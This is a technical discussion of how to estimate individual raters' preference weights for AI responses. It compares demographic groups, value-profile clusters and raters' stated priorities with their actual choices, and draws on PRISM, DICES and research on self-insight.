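Researchers can also group raters by how they judge. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) does this with short descriptions of each rater's values. One language model takes some of a rater's judgments and lists values that could explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model, trained on data from other raters, uses this profile to predict the rater's remaining judgments.

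To form clusters, they drew 100 profiles at random and searched for the set of two, four or eight that best predicted the training raters' judgments, with each rater matched to the best-fitting profile in the set. They then assigned each new rater to a cluster using some of that rater's judgments and tested the predictions on others. This method doesn't require raters to have judged the same items.

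The next table covers three datasets: an American opinion survey (OpinionQA, about 10,000 people and 77 questions), ratings of hateful comments (864 people) and DICES-990 (160 people). The figures show how much each kind of information about a rater lowers the log loss, compared with having none.

| Information about the rater | OpinionQA | Hateful comments | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single trait | 0.091 (political ideology) | 0.010 (importance of religion) | 0.002 (country) |
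| All recorded traits | 0.128 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Two clusters | 0.088 | −0.004 | 0.064 |
| Four clusters | 0.109 | 0.029 | 0.093 |
| Eight clusters | 0.121 | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| Up to 32 of the rater's own judgments (16 for DICES) | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.105 |

Sorensen's dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), describes the clusters as "far more predictive than demographic groupings of the same size". This is true of DICES, where four clusters raised accuracy from 71.8% to 76.4% and demographic traits didn't raise it at all. But it overstates the results on OpinionQA, where four clusters did only somewhat better than political ideology and all the traits together did better than eight clusters. One OpinionQA cluster consisted almost entirely of conservatives, so the method had largely reproduced a division by ideology. On PRISM, which supplied only about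 8,000 comparisons, the results were too noisy to rank the methods.

The comparison also favours the clusters, because a rater's cluster depends on that person's own judgments of similar items. For a new user who hasn't judged anything yet, only demographic traits can help. The result for traits on DICES may also be too pessimistic, because half of the 160 raters were used for testing, which left about 80 for learning how the traits matter.

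The clusters also may not reflect different weights. On DICES, the two-cluster solution separates raters with a high tolerance for offensive language from raters who react strongly to negativity, which is mainly a difference in overall severity. To find out whether the clusters also weigh kinds of harm differently, researchers would have to estimate a constant and a set of weights for each cluster, as for any other group.

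### From a group's average to a person's weights

An accurate group average can still be a poor predictor for individual members. In the example of politics and cultural content, the groups' average weights differed by 0.09, while individuals' weights had a standard deviation of 0.21. If we pick one person at random from each group, the person from the group with the higher average has the higher weight only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% accuracy of guessing without knowing their politics. The same calculation gives only 81% for the much larger difference in severity between South Asian and White raters in DICES.

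The reverse inference, from one member to the group, is just as unreliable. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked what share of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. If the true share is 60%, any one member's yes-or-no answer misses it by 40 or 60 percentage points. They found that a single estimate by a language model was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' answers. The model has this advantage because it estimates the group's share directly, so the advantage doesn't extend to predicting what a particular member thinks.

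A hierarchical model can use group averages without treating them as facts about individuals, by shrinking each rater's estimate towards the average of the rater's group instead of the whole pool. This helps members of unusual groups, whom the pooled average would misrepresent, if the group is large enough for its average to be reliable. How soon a rater's own judgments become more informative than the group depends on the task. In Sorensen and colleagues' experiments, all eleven traits in OpinionQA together were more informative than eight of a person's own answers but less informative than sixteen. On DICES and the hateful comments, a single judgment by the rater was more informative than all the traits combined.

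## Comparing what raters say they value with how they choose

Researchers can also ask raters what they value, even before the raters have judged any responses. Three kinds of statement are common, and PRISM has all of them: importance ratings given before judging, ratings of why a response was preferred, and explanations in the rater's own words.

Before their conversations, PRISM's participants moved a slider between "Strongly disagree" and "Strongly agree" for statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Kirk and colleagues recorded each answer as a score from 0 to 100, which participants didn't see. Importance ratings collected beforehand can't be influenced by the responses a rater later sees. But they don't measure how much of one criterion the rater would give up for another, and people rate most things as important. The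 average was 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality, 87 for fluency and 81 for safety. The only criterion with a much lower average was reflecting the participant's own values, at 54.

After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite opening response had done on the same attributes. They then rated statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written" from "Very unimportant" to "Very important". These ratings concern a real choice, but a criterion's importance to one choice is different from its weight. In the logit choice model, a criterion contributes its weight times the response's advantage on that criterion. A criterion with a weight of 0.5 and an advantage of 4 units contributes 2, while one with a weight of 2 and an advantage of 0.5 units contributes 1. A rater could therefore honestly name the criterion with the smaller weight as the main reason.

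PRISM's data fit this. Chen and colleagues found that participants' ratings of their reasons closely followed how well they thought the response had done on the same attribute (a standardised coefficient of 0.55), but hardly followed measured differences between the responses (0.03 for length). Participants gave both kinds of rating after choosing, so some may also have worked out their reasons afterwards.

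Free text can reveal criteria that the researchers never listed, but a rater who doesn't mention a criterion may still give it weight. What people mention also depends on the question. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), safety keywords appeared in 2.5% of the reasons given for particular choices in HelpSteer2, but in 10.7% of the general wishes in PRISM's survey. Tone keywords appeared in 3.6% and 25.5%, respectively. Different people wrote the two sets of texts, and HelpSteer2's prompts seldom involved safety, so the gap doesn't show that anyone was inconsistent.

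### Stated importance and ratings in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues averaged each participant's reason and performance ratings and found that both averages correlated only weakly with stated importance. They suggest several explanations, using safety as an example. Participants may struggle to describe their preferences in general terms, or may say what they think the researchers want to hear. They may care about safety but find none of the responses safe, or never discuss a topic where safety matters.

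These correlations compare one kind of statement with another. Comparing statements with estimated weights is harder, because PRISM's participants had a median of only six conversations. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. They estimate from simulations that the correlation is about 0.04 for length, the criterion on which people differed most. With estimates that unreliable, even perfectly accurate statements about length would have a correlation of only about 0.29 with the estimated weights.

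A regression can avoid this problem by testing whether stated importance predicts weights across the whole pool:

$$P_a(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k (\beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ak} + u_{ak})(x_{Ak} - x_{Bk})\Big)$$

Here S_ak is how important rater a says criterion k is, relative to that rater's other answers. β_k is the average weight, γ_k is how much the weight rises with stated importance, and u_ak is the part of the rater's weight that the statement doesn't predict. Suppose β_k is 1 and γ_k is 0.5. A rater whose stated importance for criterion k is one standard deviation above their own average has an expected weight of 1.5, and a rater one standard deviation below has an expected weight of 0.5. If γ_k is zero, the statement doesn't help predict the weight.

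Chen and colleagues ran a version of this regression without the u_ak term on the ratings of opening responses. They measured each attribute in three ways. The table shows the average γ over the seven attributes, in points on the 100-point rating scale.

| Measure of the attribute | Average γ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A text feature chosen to match it, such as cautionary phrases for safety | 0.08 | 0.08 |
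| A mix of twelve text features, weighted to predict how participants perceived the attribute | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Other participants' average rating of the model on that attribute | 0.93 | 0.23 |

Participants who said they valued safety didn't favour responses with more cautionary phrases, but they gave somewhat higher scores to models that other people found safe. The link was specific to the attribute, since the average γ fell to −0.06 when the researchers paired each stated priority with the ratings for a different attribute. Stated importance therefore seems to contain some information about weights, provided the criterion is measured as people perceive it. Part of the advantage of perceived safety over phrase counts may come from averaging over many people, which reduces noise.

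The effect is still less than one point, which is small compared with the 5.6 points for one standard deviation of extra length. A pooled model ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Adding the importance ratings changed its accuracy by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points, depending on how they entered the model. In *Drift* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo predicted individual preferences from participants' self-descriptions and stated preferences, and was right about 57% of the time.

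Participants' specific requests were more informative about length than their survey ratings. The survey didn't ask about length, but some participants brought it up in their written feedback. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations, including later ones. A one-standard-deviation increase in such requests was associated with a 0.78-point lower weight. The relative importance participants gave the seven surveyed attributes didn't detectably predict the weight on length. Adding the requests and other specific comments to the pooled model raised its accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. The rules for detecting requests missed roughly four in five, so a direct question about preferred length might do better.

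### Matching explanations to discovered features

Movva and colleagues had a language model judge whether written explanations matched the features of 5,000 random pairs in Community Alignment. Of the explanations, 60.4% matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for random inactive ones. Every feature matched at least 32 explanations, and the most common one matched 866.

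The neural network that discovered the features never saw the explanations, so this is good evidence that the features capture differences people notice and consider relevant. The 33.3% baseline also shows how easily a vague explanation can match a feature.

But the check doesn't validate any individual rater's weights, because it pools all raters' explanations and never compares them with the weights fitted to each rater. A rater with a weight of 0.2 on lists and one with a weight of 2 could both write "I liked the list", and both would count as a match. An explanation that names one feature also doesn't show how much the rater values that feature relative to another.

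A test of individual weights would count how often each rater mentions a feature when it is active and compare this with the rater's fitted weight. Few raters have written enough explanations for this. A typical rater, with 67 choices and explanations for 44% of them, would have explained about four choices in which a given feature was active, because only four of the 32 features are active in each pair.

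### Studies of self-insight

Psychologists have compared stated and fitted weights for decades, using a method called policy capturing or judgment analysis. The method estimates one person's weights from many judgments, using the lens model regression that Doherty and colleagues describe. To study self-insight, researchers also ask the person how much each cue counted. This literature includes Reilly and Doherty's *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992). Chen and colleagues conclude from the literature that self-insight is real but partial and depends on how researchers measure it.

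In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included their colleagues'. They recognised the policies they had stated themselves no better than those fitted to their decisions. Some of the difficulty may therefore lie in recognising any description of a policy, accurate or not.

Two recent studies reached different conclusions about how well people know their own weights. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked people to choose between imaginary high schools and then to say what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. They concluded that people don't know their own weights very well. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied choices between rental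 homes and between films, and concluded that people often know how they choose.

| | Cash and Oppenheimer, first study | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choices per person | 14, among three schools | 100, between two homes or films |
| Attributes | 7 | 9 |
| Method of comparison | Across people, for each attribute | Across attributes, for each person |
| Average correlation of stated and fitted weights | 0.52 | Homes: 0.80 and 0.86; films: 0.57 |
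| Benchmark | 0.79 for simulated people with perfect self-knowledge | About 0.63 (homes) and 0.32 (films) for paid observers |

Much of the difference could come from the method of comparison. Suppose everyone gives location the most weight and decor the least, and says so. Each person's stated and actual weights would correlate highly across attributes, even if the stated weights didn't predict how people differ. The correlation across people is the relevant one for studying differences between raters, and it ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 in Cash and Oppenheimer's four studies.

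Those figures probably understate self-knowledge, though. Fourteen choices give noisy estimates of seven weights, so Cash and Oppenheimer calculated the benchmark of 0.79 by simulating people who followed their stated weights exactly. Unlike real people, the simulated people never chose carelessly, so the benchmark is probably too high.

Morris and colleagues also tested whether people could have inferred their weights just by watching themselves choose. They showed each participant's choices to a stranger and paid the stranger to guess the weights accurately. The strangers were less accurate than the participants, so the participants probably knew something about their weights that they had not inferred from their choices.

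Morris and colleagues criticise studies from the 1970s and 1980s for assuming that everyone adds up weighted attributes. In their own data, this rule described only 40% of participants, while the rest used shortcuts such as relying on a single attribute. More generally, Rakow (2014) argues in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that a self-insight study tries to recover a person's policy twice, once from their judgments and once from their own description. Either attempt can fail, so a mismatch between the two doesn't prove that the person has poor self-knowledge.

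People may also claim to use more criteria than they do. At the end of their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues asked participants who had completed all five sessions to score how much each attribute had influenced them. These scores differed most from the importance estimated from participants' choices among the people whose answers were most stable. The researchers think this is because these people used few attributes but still reported several as relevant. With rankings instead of scores, the gap didn't differ significantly between more and less stable participants.

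All these studies listed the attributes for every option. Raters of AI responses have no such list, which may make it harder for them to report their own weights.

### What a mismatch can mean

Suppose a rater divides 100 points between two criteria, giving 60 to safety and 40 to helpfulness. If the points apply to one unit of each criterion, the safety weight should be 1.5 times the helpfulness weight. But the weights estimated from the rater's choices are 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety.

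The rater may have poor self-knowledge, in which case the fitted weights should predict new choices better than the stated ones. If one response is a unit safer and the other a unit more helpful, the fitted weights predict that the rater will pick the safer one 31% of the time, and the stated weights predict 62%. Over 40 such pairs, that is about 12 safer choices versus 25, a difference that is easy to detect.

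The responses may also have varied too little in safety. If only six of the rater's pairs differed in safety, by one unit each, the standard error of the safety weight would be at least 0.82. The 95% interval would run from about −1.4 to 1.8, which includes the stated value of 1.5. Researchers should check this interval before looking for a psychological explanation.

Or the rater and the researchers may mean different things by "safe". Suppose the rater's true weight on safety is 1.5, but the researchers' safety scores correlate at 0.2 with the rater's view of which responses are safe. If safety and helpfulness vary independently, the estimated safety weight will be at most about 0.3. Asking the rater to score some responses for safety would reveal the mismatch. The PRISM results make this explanation plausible, since the link between statements and ratings depended so much on how the researchers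 measured each attribute.

Finally, the rater may have given a socially desirable answer. Valuing safety sounds responsible, and a slider lets raters call it important without ranking it above anything else. Making them divide a fixed number of points at least forces that choice. If social pressure raises everyone's answers by the same amount, the differences between raters remain informative. The regression with γ allows for this, because a constant shift in S changes only the estimate of β.

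### Using stated weights as a prior

Stated preferences don't have to be accurate to be useful. A hierarchical model normally shrinks a rater's estimate towards the population average, but it can shrink it towards a value predicted from the rater's statement instead:

$$w_{ak} \sim \text{Normal}\big(\mu_k + \gamma_k S_{ak},\; \tau_k^2(1-\rho_k^2)\big)$$

Here S_ak is standardised across raters, ρ_k is the correlation between stated and true weights, and γ_k equals ρ_k τ_k. Researchers should estimate γ_k from the choices instead of assuming that raters' statements are accurate. If the statements are uninformative, γ_k will be close to zero and the model will shrink its estimates towards the ordinary average.

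For example, the rater from the earlier section had an estimate of +0.50 on prose from their own 16 judgments alone. With a population average of −0.37 and τ of 0.42, the ordinary model shrank that estimate to −0.01. If the rater had also said they liked prose, with a score two standard deviations above the average, and ρ were 0.5, the prior mean would rise to +0.05 and the final estimate to +0.21.

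The value of a statement can be expressed as a number of judgments. Using the earlier approximation that each judgment adds 1/4 to the precision of a weight, a statement is worth

$$\frac{4}{\tau^2} \cdot \frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

judgments.

| Correlation of stated and true weights (ρ) | Judgments saved if τ = 0.42 | Judgments saved if τ = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 28 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 147 |

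Asking raters what they value helps more for criteria on which they differ less, because it takes many choices to detect small differences. A question that takes a few seconds could therefore be worth asking even if the correlation between what raters say and how they choose is 0.5. PRISM's general importance ratings seem much less informative than that, so specific questions, such as whether the rater prefers lists or prose, are better.

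Weights estimated with a prior based on the rater's statements can't be used to test self-insight. The prior pulls the weights towards the statements, so the two would agree to some extent even if the rater's choices provided no support. To test self-insight, researchers should fit the weights without the statements.
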